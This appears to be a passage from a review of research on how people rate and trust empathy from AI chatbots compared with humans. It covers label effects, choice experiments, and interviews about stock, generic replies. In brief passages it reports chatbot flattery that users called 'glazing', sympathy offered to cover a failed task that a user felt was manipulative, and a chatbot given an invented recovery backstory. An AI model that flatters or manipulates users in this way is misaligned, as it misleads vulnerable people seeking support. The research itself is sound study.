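The models in these comparisons are now old, and those in the stickiness study are the oldest. In *HEART* (2026), Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. People and models continued the same 300 support conversations, and the researchers sorted their replies into 15 strategies. Models relied more heavily than people did on a few strategies, chiefly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. The gap between the most and least used strategy was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the model families. Raters still preferred the model's reply in 47% of comparisons and the person's in 36%.

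The exception was 20 conversations in which the user was angry, sceptical or resistant to help, where the leading models did no better than the average person. Models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere, while people more often acknowledged the tension or set a boundary.

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2026 models as therapists: GPT 5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2. The researchers, most of whom work at the digital health company Sword Health, gave each model real therapy transcripts cut off partway through and had it write the therapist's next turn. The models asked far more questions than the human therapists, often when the patient had already said enough to move on. This reverses the pattern in the older models, perhaps because of the therapist role, changes in the models, or both.

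The repetition seems to have persisted, as the 2026 models tended to follow one kind of move with another of the same kind. They would continue an exercise that a human therapist had begun, but almost never started one. The models also differed from one another, and GLM was closest to the human therapists. GPT asked about half as many questions when it ran whole sessions with a simulated patient. Baldo and colleagues used different categories from the earlier studies and compared typed replies with spoken therapy, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 0.27. But they make it unlikely that one fixed template describes every current model in every role.

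### Why a template can please once and wear thin later

People who rate replies in an experiment see only a few, each written to a different stranger. Each reply opens by restating the problem and treating the feeling as reasonable, which are good signs that the writer was paying attention. *HEART* adds that models avoid the hesitation, bluntness and fatigue that sometimes appear in human replies. Raters who read each reply only once may well prefer a reliable formula to human replies of uneven quality.

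A regular user sees the same opening after an argument with a flatmate, a failed exam and a cancelled visit home. Once users can predict that the chatbot will validate whatever they type, the validation is no longer evidence that it has understood their particular situation. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to miss the pattern the first few times and notice it after repeated use, though they did not test this. Such a change would fit the decline in appeal that researchers have found over four weeks, but novelty also wears off for other reasons. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might also adapt to its user, but none of these studies examined this.

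People interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) used the word "glazing" for the constant agreement and flattery they got from chatbots. Some asked for pushback or for both sides of an issue, but even those who recognised the flattery were still drawn to it.

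## Rating experiments: the reply, the label and the claim to feel

Readers usually rate a chatbot's supportive reply as more empathic than a person's, but they rate the same reply lower if they think a machine wrote it. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for both effects in *AI-Generated Empathy*. They also find that people tend to prefer empathy from a human even when they rate the AI's higher, which they call a paradox.

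### Ratings of the reply itself

Ong and colleagues reviewed 23 studies. In the most common design, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*, researchers collected human and AI replies to short descriptions of someone who needed support, and a separate group rated how empathic each reply seemed. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* pooled the results for the review. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with a pooled Hedges' g of 0.54.

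Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in SDs:

g = (average rating of AI replies − average rating of human replies) / SD of the ratings

The full formula for g also corrects slightly for small samples. On a five-point scale where ratings have an SD of 1 point, a g of 0.54 is about half a point. If the ratings follow a bell curve and someone picks one AI reply and one human reply at random, the AI reply will be rated higher about 65% of the time and the human reply about 35%.

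The gap looks larger in health care. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared LLM chatbots with health professionals. The chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both about dermatology. When they combined the 13 studies with usable data, all on ChatGPT, the average difference was 0.87 SD, which they put at roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

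Some of this gap probably reflects the doctors' circumstances. The best-known study, by Ayers and colleagues (2023), took its questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers for free. Clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic and only 4.6% of the doctors', but doctors writing quick forum answers may not be trying to comfort anyone. Length also matters, since in Soroudi's 2024 comparison with plastic surgery staff, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than the staff's, while its brief answers scored about the same, with no significant difference.

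Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question. Maida's 2024 study used a validated ten-question scale that runs from 10 to 50, and ChatGPT beat the neurologists by only 1.38 points. The raters stood in for the patients who had asked the questions. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and serious in six.

A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), reports much the same result from eight studies, but it is not independent confirmation because the earlier review includes some of the same studies. In one of the shared studies, by Armbruster and colleagues (2024), 64 patients rated answers to other people's questions without knowing who had written them. They gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors 2.70.

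### Against people trained to listen

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with stronger human writers. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, half about good experiences and half about bad ones. In two of the four experiments, ten members of the public wrote the human replies, and the researchers kept only those from the five most compassionate writers. In the other two, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline wrote the human replies. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used them all.

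Participants read one human and one AI reply to each account. They scored both for compassion from 1 to 5 and picked the one that dealt better with the experience. In the first experiment, which hid the sources, 54 participants gave the AI replies an average of 4.08 and those from selected members of the public 3.50. The AI's lead over the helpline volunteers was larger, at 0.83 points when participants did not know the sources. Its lead was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

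The helpline volunteers did no better than the selected members of the public. The volunteers had trained to help callers by telephone, where they can use their tone of voice and ask what the caller means. In the experiment, they had to write one message to someone they could not question. The results therefore show that GPT-4 writes better single messages than five helpline volunteers, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

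Gaps measured in SDs are hard to compare across these experiments. The 0.58-point gap in the first experiment equals 0.73 SD, while Gueorguieva and colleagues' 0.47-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and their paid writers was only 0.39 SD. The SD figures differ more than the point gaps partly because Ovsyannikova and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings over ten accounts before calculating the spread, and averages vary less than single ratings. The pooled figure of 0.54 SD may mix the two methods, so it is best taken as a rough guide.

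Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, uses the wisdom of crowds to explain how a system without feelings could write better sympathy than most people. When hundreds of people guess an animal's weight, the average is usually closer than most of the single guesses because the errors cancel out. An LLM has learned from a vast number of people's attempts at comfort, so its reply may likewise lack the clumsy remarks that individuals make. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," Thornton says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. If that is right, the AI's lead should shrink when the human replies are good, and in at least one later experiment it did.

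### What the label does

In two of their experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see or not see who had written each reply. The labels cut the AI's lead by more than half, from 0.65 points to 0.27 over the selected members of the public and from 0.83 to 0.38 over the helpline volunteers. Participants who saw the labels still picked the AI's reply over the volunteer's 62% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not.

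In that comparison, both the label and the text differed. Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues varied only the label in nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in 2025. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* describes one of these studies, in which participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds. The researchers told some of them that an AI was generating a reply, and the others that another participant was writing one. In fact, an AI generated every reply. Each reply responded to the participant's own story and expressed understanding, shared feeling and concern.

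Participants who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. They also reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across different reply lengths, waiting times and LLMs.

The AI label lowered ratings most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, and less for those that mainly showed understanding. This fits the view that a machine can understand a situation without sharing the feeling. A general dislike of AI explains the pattern less well, since it should lower ratings for every kind of reply by about the same amount.

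Some participants in the "human" group suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped with their reply. The more they suspected this, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. However, Rubin, Perry and colleagues did not manipulate suspicion, so replies that felt hollow could have made people suspect AI. If suspicion does lower ratings, the true effect of the label is probably larger than these studies suggest, because some of the "human" group did not fully believe the label.

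An LLM wrote every reply in these studies, so they cannot show how a real person's reply would have been rated. *AI can help people feel heard*, a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, varied both whether a person or an AI wrote the reply and whether it was labelled as human or AI. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with, received a reply, and rated how heard and understood they felt, how accurate the reply was and how connected they felt to the responder. The AI's replies scored higher on all of these measures, and replies labelled as human scored higher than those labelled as AI.

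In ordinary life the label is usually true. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that when Yin, Jia and Wakslak labelled both kinds of reply correctly, people felt equally heard by the human and the AI. The AI's better text roughly offset the negative effect of its label. Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* adds that the AI's replies were associated with more hope and less distress, and that people with a favourable view of AI marked its replies down less.

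With therapy transcripts, the label reversed the result. Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain recruited 84 graduate students in clinical psychology, all of whom had done three to six months of clinical internship, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine…*. The students read excerpts from three real therapy sessions and three generated by a customised version of ChatGPT. They rated them for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness:

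- With the sources hidden, the AI's excerpts scored higher on all three qualities.
- With the labels swapped, the students preferred the excerpts that they wrongly believed came from a human.
- With the true sources revealed, the real therapists scored higher on all three.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because the same students went through all three phases, so by the last one they could have guessed what the researchers were studying. They were also training for the job the AI was imitating, and may have wanted the human to do it better. Ovsyannikova and colleagues avoided the first problem by showing each participant either all the labels or none.

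When people know the true source, they can rate AI replies higher than human ones (Ovsyannikova), about the same (Yin) or lower (Pareek and Jain). The AI label lowered the ratings each time, but whether it lowered them enough to remove the AI's lead depended on who was judging and how good the human replies were.

### Choosing a human over a higher-rated reply

Outside experiments, people can choose whom to ask for support. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants this choice and always told them the true source of the empathy.

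In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations. In one, they go to tell their father how much they care about him and find that he has died in his sleep. Each time, participants wrote three words for how they felt and chose between two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI". They then rated a reply from the chosen deck, which a person or ChatGPT had written in advance for that situation. They did this 16 or 20 times.

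In the last study, each participant described six experiences of their own for which they would appreciate empathy, and said for each whether they wanted a reply from a human or an AI. They later received replies to up to two of the six from the sources they had picked. A different online participant wrote each human reply.

| Participants | Writers of the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
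|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults, own experiences | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The first row shows the lead on a combined rating of quality, and the other rows show the lead on empathy alone. In the last three studies, the AI also led by a similar margin on how heard people felt, measured by asking whether the reply made them feel comforted, cared for and validated.

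The preference for humans is consistent but mild. Participants chose the AI in about 40% of cases, and in both studies of adults about a quarter chose it most of the time. With 20 free choices, some participants may have tried both decks out of curiosity, which would pull the figures towards 50%. Rubin, Perry and colleagues found what looks like a stronger preference. Their participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot at once.

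The AI's higher ratings also need qualifying, because only people who had chosen the AI rated its replies. In the study of participants' own experiences, the comparison of ratings covers the 119 people who received one reply of each kind and leaves out 21 who returned but had chosen the same source every time. Those who most disliked the idea of a sympathetic machine never had to rate one, so the AI's lead might have been smaller if everyone had rated its replies.

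Wenger and colleagues tested one explanation, based on Perry's argument that empathy matters because the giver has to give something up. They asked participants how much effort the responder had put into each reply. Participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies they thought had taken more effort, as Perry would expect. In the first study of students, each extra point of perceived effort went with about 1.0 more points of empathy for human replies, but only about 0.6 for AI replies.

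But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have answered as though the AI were a person, or taken a long, careful reply as a sign of effort without thinking about how it was made. Wenger and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is correct.

Perceived effort therefore cannot explain the choices in any simple way, since people who wanted the most effort should have picked the AI. But the question may not have measured what Perry means. Participants chose a deck before reading anything, and judged how much effort a reply seemed to involve only after reading it. A participant might choose "HUMAN" because another person would have spent time on the story, and then receive a short, dull reply. To test this, researchers would have to ask people what they expect to gain from each source before they choose.

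People may also simply be avoiding AI in general. Wenger and colleagues cite evidence that people dislike AI advice on relationships and moral dilemmas as well, but they did not test this explanation against one specific to empathy.

Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove the preference for human empathy. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that people who use AI more often were not more willing to choose it for empathy. This is compatible with the earlier finding that people with a favourable view of AI mark it down less, since someone may use ChatGPT at work every day, like what it writes and still prefer to talk to a person about their father.

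This is perhaps less strange than the word "paradox" suggests. Participants rate the message, but their choice of deck also reflects who they want to have read their story. Many people would rather get a clumsy note from a colleague than a well-written card from a shop, and they could still rate the card's wording higher without contradicting themselves.

### Claiming to feel and offering to help

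The experiments above mostly varied the source of a reply, whereas *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) varied what a chatbot said about itself. Participants imagined having chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they moved or breathed. They described the symptoms to a rule-based chatbot, mostly by pressing buttons. It listed three possible causes, with a strained muscle as the most likely and a heart attack as the least likely.

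All participants had the same conversation except for three or four sentences. In these, one version of the chatbot claimed to understand or feel with the user, another said it felt sorry for them, a third offered to help, and a fourth expressed no empathy. Afterwards, participants rated how warm and authentic the chatbot was. The authenticity questions asked, in effect, whether it was faking its identity or faking its behaviour to please the user.

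Seitz ran the experiment with a plain chatbot (355 participants) and again with one named Jan, with a photograph of a doctor (345 participants). In a third study, 361 people watched a video of a text conversation in which a human doctor used almost the same words as the chatbot.

| Version | Example | Warmth, plain chatbot | Authenticity, plain chatbot | Authenticity, chatbot "Jan" | Authenticity, human doctor |
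|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | (none) | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.97 | 5.08 |
| Feeling with the user | "I can empathize well with your situation now" | 4.91 | 4.42 | 4.19 | 5.20 |
| Feeling for the user | "I feel sorry for you" | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.22 | 4.96 |
| Offering help | "I will give my best to help you" | 4.78 | 4.90 | 4.82 | 5.02 |

Every kind of empathy made the chatbot seem warmer. Claims to feel also lowered its authenticity rating, by about a point in the plain version and about three quarters of a point for Jan. Offers of help lowered the rating by only half as much in the plain version and made no significant difference to it for Jan. None of the sentences significantly lowered the human doctor's authenticity rating, which suggests that people found the words hollow because they came from a machine.

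Giving the chatbot a human name and photograph did not make its feelings more believable. Participants found this version, Jan, slightly warmer than the plain chatbot but less authentic overall, perhaps because the name and photograph were also fake.

Warmth and authenticity pulled trust in opposite directions. In the study of the plain chatbot, each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 more points of trust, and each extra point of authenticity with 0.28 more. The version that felt with the user gained 0.68 points of warmth and lost 1.02 of authenticity, so its estimated effect on trust through the two was:

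(0.68 × 0.36) + (−1.02 × 0.28) = 0.24 − 0.29 = −0.05

That is close to zero, and empathy had no significant overall effect on trust or on willingness to use the chatbot. The same was true in the other two studies, including the one with the human doctor. Seitz's results suggest that when the chatbot claimed to feel, lower perceived authenticity offset the trust gained from warmth. Even this assumes that warmth and authenticity affected trust, though participants rated all three in the same questionnaire. The results do not show that claims to feel made people trust the chatbot less than if it had expressed no empathy.

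The experiment also doesn't show that people trust practical help over sympathy, because the version that "helped" gave the same diagnosis and advice as the others and only added a promise to do its best. One sentence in the version that felt with the user, "I can well understand your concerns", claims understanding more than feeling. Even that may sound false from a chatbot that has just processed a few button presses. The experiment cannot show how people would react to an LLM that proved its understanding by mentioning what they were afraid of.

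Seitz submitted the paper in 2023 and used a scripted chatbot, so the scores are out of date. The closest thing to a later test is the studies by Rubin, Perry and colleagues, which used LLMs. They too found that attributing a reply to AI lowers its ratings most when the reply expresses shared feeling and care.

### Live conversations

Participants in *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) talked with a partner instead of reading a finished reply. The study analysed 155 text conversations, 96 with a chatbot and 59 with another person. Online workers read a news article, wrote a short essay about it and then discussed it with their partner. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and were instructed to act like a highly empathetic person and write at most two sentences at a time. Nobody told participants outright that they were talking to a chatbot, but its messages began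 with "Bot:".

This time participants rated the humans as more empathetic than the chatbots. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether their partner "had genuine empathy", they gave the humans an average of 5.42 and the chatbots 4.04. On more detailed questions, scored from 0 to 4, they rated the chatbots 0.75 points lower for experiencing emotions similar to the participant's, but only 0.33 lower for seeing the participant's point of view. Participants felt equally close to both kinds of partner.

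The chatbots nevertheless did better on conversation quality, which participants rated in one of the two datasets. This result comes from statistical models that account for perceived empathy or closeness, not from a simple comparison of averages. The chatbots' advantage was greatest when participants saw little empathy in their partner. Participants usually rated a conversation poorly if they saw little empathy in a human partner, but could still rate it well if the partner was a chatbot. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expect less empathy from a chatbot and adjust their judgement.

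The chatbots' lower empathy ratings could have come from the label "Bot:" or from what the chatbots wrote. Liu and colleagues could not test this directly because they had no group that was unaware of the chatbot. GPT-4o, which was not told which partner was which, also rated the humans as more empathic (4.98 against 4.10). That hints at a real difference in the text. However, GPT-4o's ratings barely matched the participants' own, and it could tell humans from chatbots slightly better than chance. Ratings from a simpler model, trained on word use in conversations between people, showed no difference.

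An analysis with other software found that the chatbots expressed more emotional reactions than the people did, but much less often put the other person's feelings or experience into words. If that is accurate, the chatbots' empathy consisted largely of emotional reactions, which people doubt in a machine, with little of the part that people might have accepted.

### Why the results differ

Recipients, like outside readers, can prefer the AI's replies to a human's. Yin's participants received replies about their own real problems, and they felt more heard by the AI's text when the label was the same. The participants in Wenger and colleagues' last study were also recipients, and they gave the AI slightly higher ratings even though they knew the source.

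The AI's lead may be smaller, though, when raters are the recipients. Wenger and colleagues reused accounts and replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues in one of their studies. Ovsyannikova's participants read the replies as outsiders, with the labels visible, and rated the AI 0.27 to 0.50 points higher on a five-point scale. Wenger's participants imagined that the events had happened to them and rated the AI only 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale. They were also students and had chosen the source themselves, so the comparison is only suggestive. The small lead also fits Thornton's explanation, since the same study had the best human writers.

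The form of the exchange probably matters more. A reply of a hundred words or more has room for the usual template of validation, paraphrasing and advice, but a two-sentence limit leaves out most of it. The participants in Liu's study were also discussing the news, not personal losses such as a bereavement or a lost job, so the chatbot had less distress to respond to. In Ovsyannikova's experiments, GPT-4's lead was largest for bad experiences.

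The wording of the question may explain much of the difference in ratings. Wenger and colleagues asked whether "the response was empathetic", which someone can accept while believing that machines feel nothing. Liu and colleagues asked whether the partner had *genuine* empathy, so anyone who thinks a chatbot has no feelings has a reason to give it a low score, however good its messages are. A fair test would be to ask the same people both questions about the same conversation.

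Hiding the source raises the AI's empathy ratings in every experiment that compares hidden with labelled sources. Blind ratings therefore overstate how empathic a chatbot will seem to people who know it is an AI, as most users of companion chatbots do. Experiments with true labels are a better guide for these users. Across those experiments, raters judged a single chatbot reply anywhere from slightly less to moderately more empathic than a stranger's.

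Most of these results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced, so the size of the AI's lead in the text is out of date, though raters in the more recent *HEART* comparison still preferred the models overall. The label effect depends more on what people believe about machines than on how well the machines write. It could fade as people get used to AI, as Tagesson and Stenseke expect, but better writing alone might not remove it. In Wenger and colleagues' last study, registered in June 2025, people still chose a human more often than not.

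The humans in these experiments were almost always strangers. Cameron says in the Penn State interview that people might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them well, but that it is an open question how they would weigh this against a better reply. Wenger raises the same question about a chatbot that someone has talked to for a long time. He also suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. The experiments on choice did not test this, since they always offered a person as the alternative.

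## Interviews and surveys: feeling understood, and vague answers to specific problems

People in rating experiments usually judge one reply at a time. People who take their own troubles to a chatbot see many replies and can say which ones made them feel understood and which put them off. Interviews and diaries record these reactions in users' own words. They are useful for learning why someone came to trust a chatbot or gave up on it, but they can't reliably show how many people did.

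### What users take as signs of understanding

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans about what empathy means to them. All had used ChatGPT, and the researchers recruited only people who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Their descriptions of empathy had five components. Three happen inside the supporter: understanding the other person, resonating (feeling a matching emotion) and caring. The other two are visible: expressing empathy through words and tone, and helping by giving practical advice or challenging a mistaken view.

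Most participants thought chatbots could understand users, express empathy and help, but could not resonate with users' feelings or care about them. One said that a chatbot understands only "on a theoretical level". Another thought you could "fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because it was comforting. Similarly, in the label experiments, labelling a reply as AI-written lowered its ratings most when the reply expressed shared feeling.

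Participants felt that a chatbot understood them when it did more than repeat their words, discussed their situation in depth, remembered earlier details or asked a perceptive question. A woman whose father had died said that her chatbot recalled past conversations and used them to explain why she felt as she did. Another participant felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot suggested reasons for his feelings that he hadn't mentioned.

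Participants also saw help as part of empathy, which fits the earlier finding that people often say they felt heard because the other person made an effort. A few felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration. One complained that the chatbot responded to the irritation but ignored the error.

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, the participants wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations, and 22 of them shared 75 transcripts. All 24 valued information that fitted their situation, and the researchers report that accurate understanding was crucial to trust.

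Users helped create this understanding themselves. Seventeen participants had learned to shape the replies by adding background, correcting the chatbot or rewriting their standing instructions to it. One, called Xiam in the study, recorded feeling "a little bit of unseen/disconnection" after a conversation. Xiam then changed the instructions and, in the next diary entry, reported feeling "more seen by this prompt".

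In the transcripts of 14 participants, the chatbot usually responded to an emotional difficulty by reflecting the feeling back, often with a stock opening such as "It sounds like you're going through..." or "That must be very...". Volpato and colleagues write that this "probably" made people feel heard, but they did not ask participants about these replies. The chatbot also asked a personal question within its first three messages in 42 of the 75 conversations, and it gave tailored advice in many. Any of these might explain why some diaries mention feeling heard.

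A reply with a stock opening can still be specific. "It sounds like you're going through" can be followed by an exact description of the user's problem or by "a difficult time". Researchers who count repeated tactics score both replies the same way, but a user would probably notice the difference.

*Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 adults and interviewed 17 about using chatbots to cope with social anxiety. For interviewees with severe symptoms, even slight signs of empathy increased trust. One mentioned the warm tone of the text and the spinning circle that showed the chatbot was "thinking". Interviewees with milder symptoms cared more about accuracy and reliability. Only 9 of the 111 survey respondents who showed signs of social anxiety had used a chatbot for it, so few were speaking from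 experience.

### Replies that would fit anyone

Manage Your Life Online (MYLO) is a rule-based chatbot that asks questions and gives no advice. It looks for key terms in the user's latest message and picks a prewritten question, so a user who feels nervous might get "What do you do when you feel nervous?" It avoids repeating a question within 20 exchanges but otherwise ignores the earlier conversation.

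Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, gave the chatbot MYLO to 24 Western Australians aged 16 to 24 for four weeks in late 2023. All had experienced anxiety or depression. Thirteen stayed to the end and gave interviews. A 17-year-old said that when a problem was "quite specific, it would only give general answers". Another participant described explaining something and then being asked about it. A 19-year-old said one reply "jolted me backwards out of the conversation". Wrightson-Hester and colleagues report that generic or repeated questions interrupted the flow of conversation and made participants disengage.

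Users rated 41% of their 90 conversations with MYLO unhelpful and only 16% helpful. Among the 13 who finished the study, distress about their main problem still fell by an average of 3.8 points on a 20-point scale. The study had no control group, so the fall may have had nothing to do with MYLO. But it shows that people can find a chatbot's conversations unhelpful and still feel better a month later.

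Some participants also wanted advice, which MYLO does not give, and six of the 13 compared it with chatbots such as ChatGPT. An earlier group had tested a less developed version in autumn 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. They rated how much the sessions hindered them at 1.76 out of 5, while the 2023 group rated the improved version at 2.49. The groups were small and contained different people, but the increase is what one would expect if ChatGPT had raised users' standards. The general questions were also useful to one participant, who found it frustrating to be asked for more but said that this sometimes showed a problem to be more complicated than it had seemed.

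In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) asked eight people who work or volunteer in mental health and social care to role-play their own clients. In mid-2023, the participants tried Wysa, a mental health app, and Replika, mostly for 10 to 15 minutes each. "After telling it I was being abused, it wanted to do a grounding exercise," a social worker said of Wysa. A grounding exercise directs a person's attention to their surroundings, for example by having them name objects in the room. It can calm someone who is panicking, but it does nothing to stop abuse, and offering one doesn't show that the app recognized the abuse.

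Wysa also repeated the testers' own words. Therapists sometimes do this to show that they are listening, but the testers took it for a "lack of understanding". Repeating a sentence doesn't show that the chatbot understood it, and Cao and colleagues' participants also wanted more than repetition. Replika, which used a language model, also missed the point at times. For example, it recommended a video game when the social worker's character said she had no family or friends.

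These were short tests of 2023 software by people playing the most serious cases they knew. Teenagers with real experience of such a problem made a related complaint about newer systems. Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, interviewed 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had recently injured themselves. Some valued AI for asking questions and remembering details, which a journaling app did not do. But many found ChatGPT and specialised systems too generic to help when they were in acute distress about self-injury. (Safety restrictions that cut the conversation short were part of the frustration.)

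Several of these adolescents did like apps that showed ready-made coping exercises at the press of a button. But they objected when adults focused on stopping the self-harm and showed no interest in the reasons for it, and they wanted support that considered their families and cultures. A standard exercise may suit someone who asks for one, but it is a poor answer to someone who has just explained what is wrong.

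In one study, the chatbot's vague answers were about itself. For *Collective Voice*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) built an LLM chatbot called RecoveryTeller that speaks as if it had recovered from an eating disorder. Twenty-six people with eating disorders spent ten days each with RecoveryTeller and a similar chatbot that had no invented past. Eighteen felt a stronger bond with RecoveryTeller, and two with the other. But one participant asked exactly what RecoveryTeller had been through, got vague answers and concluded that "maybe it does not really understand". The participant still thought its remarks made sense, but no longer expected anything personally meaningful from it.

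Choi and colleagues separate emotional trust, the sense of being understood and supported, from epistemic trust, a readiness to rely on the guidance. The invented past strengthened emotional trust much more than epistemic trust. Asked which chatbot they trusted more, 14 participants saw no difference, seven chose RecoveryTeller and five chose the other. Some of the vagueness was deliberate, since RecoveryTeller's instructions forbade details such as body measurements, which can set off disordered eating. Choi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should explain why it leaves out such details.

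### How a vague reply might end a conversation

Suppose a woman called Nadia writes that her mother, who has dementia, has started calling her Ruth, the name of Nadia's late sister. Nadia answers to it because being corrected upsets her mother, and then drives home feeling like a liar.

A chatbot might reply to Nadia, "That sounds really hard. Caring for a parent can bring up a lot of difficult emotions. Remember to look after yourself too." This is kind, but it would also suit a man whose father is recovering from a hip operation. A more specific reply could be, "Answering to Ruth spares your mum, but you're the one who drives home feeling dishonest. Is it the pretending that hurts, or that she isn't asking for you?" If the guess is wrong, Nadia can correct it.

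The vague reply could cost the chatbot Nadia's trust in four steps:

1. She discloses something particular, perhaps with some embarrassment.
2. The chatbot sends a reply that would suit many other people.
3. She infers that it took in little beyond the general topic.
4. She gives less detail next time, or stops using it.

The inference in the third step is reasonable. A reply is evidence of understanding only if a chatbot that had understood would be more likely to send it than one that had not. Suppose a chatbot that had understood Nadia would send the vague reply 20% of the time, and one that had picked up only "mother" and "upset" would send it 80% of the time. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, then afterwards:

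chance that it understood = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

A stock reply doesn't always mean the chatbot missed the details. A rule-based app that sends one usually has missed them, but an LLM could send the same paragraph and still correctly tell Nadia who Ruth was if she asked.

The studies document the first three steps better than the fourth. The MYLO users and Wysa testers said they described specific problems and got general replies. Moylan and Doherty also had screenshots of the conversations, but the MYLO findings rest only on users' descriptions. Several Wysa testers inferred that the chatbot did not understand them. The RecoveryTeller participant made the same inference explicitly, but in response to vagueness about the chatbot's past rather than the participant's own problem.

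There is little evidence that people then disclose less or leave. MYLO users described losing interest mid-conversation. One RecoveryTeller user said they would have talked to it more often if it had described its experience more concretely. One of Cao's participants said that sympathy after a failed task made them less open. Eleven of the 24 MYLO users did not complete the final survey, but the researchers could not link the survey answers to use of the app, and one participant blamed a bout of depression for losing the motivation to use it. Nobody has followed a single user through all four steps, so the sequence as a whole is an inference. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to receive vague or specific replies and counting the details in their next message.

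Vague replies may also lead users to put in more effort at first. Xiam responded to feeling unseen by rewriting the instructions, and many of Volpato and colleagues' participants supplied more background to get better answers. LLM users can improve replies in these ways, but MYLO users had no comparable way to improve its questions. The interviews about social anxiety suggest that users who expect little may not mind vagueness at all.

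Specific replies can make users feel unheard if they rest on assumptions. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that when friends or therapists made assumptions about her, she felt they were not really hearing her. If the chatbot had told Nadia that she resented her mother, that reply would quite possibly have been worse than the vague one. Phrasing such a guess as a question lowers that risk.

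### Small samples of willing users

An interview study can show that a reaction exists and how the person explains it. It can also be fairly good at finding common reactions. If 10% of users react in some way, the chance that at least one of 21 randomly chosen users does so is:

1 − 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.89

A small interview study gives only a rough estimate of how common a reaction is. Thirteen of Volpato's 24 participants worried about replies that misunderstood their situation or misled them. Even if the 24 had been a random sample, the true share among all such users could plausibly be from about 35% to 72%. Interview counts can also be too low, because someone who doesn't mention a worry may still have it.

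None of the samples was random. Cao's participants had all found a chatbot empathic, so the study cannot show how many users do. Volpato's participants used chatbots for support every week and were not taking medication for their mental health. That excluded people who tried a chatbot once, got a vague answer and never returned, though they could best describe the last step of the sequence. The MYLO interviews also covered only those who stayed. These studies therefore probably underrepresent people who left because of vague answers. Moylan and Doherty's testers may have been too critical, because professionals have reasons to find fault with software designed to do part of their job.

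### How much personalisation matters beside other things

In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) used a larger survey to compare personalisation with other influences on trust. They questioned 1,343 people in the US and six European countries who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the chatbot, such as whether it adapted to them, kept their information private or made prejudiced assumptions. The researchers fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how each perception related to trust and perceived benefits, and how those two related to frequency of use.

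| What users perceived | Link to trust | Link to perceived benefits | Combined link to use |
|---|---|---|---|
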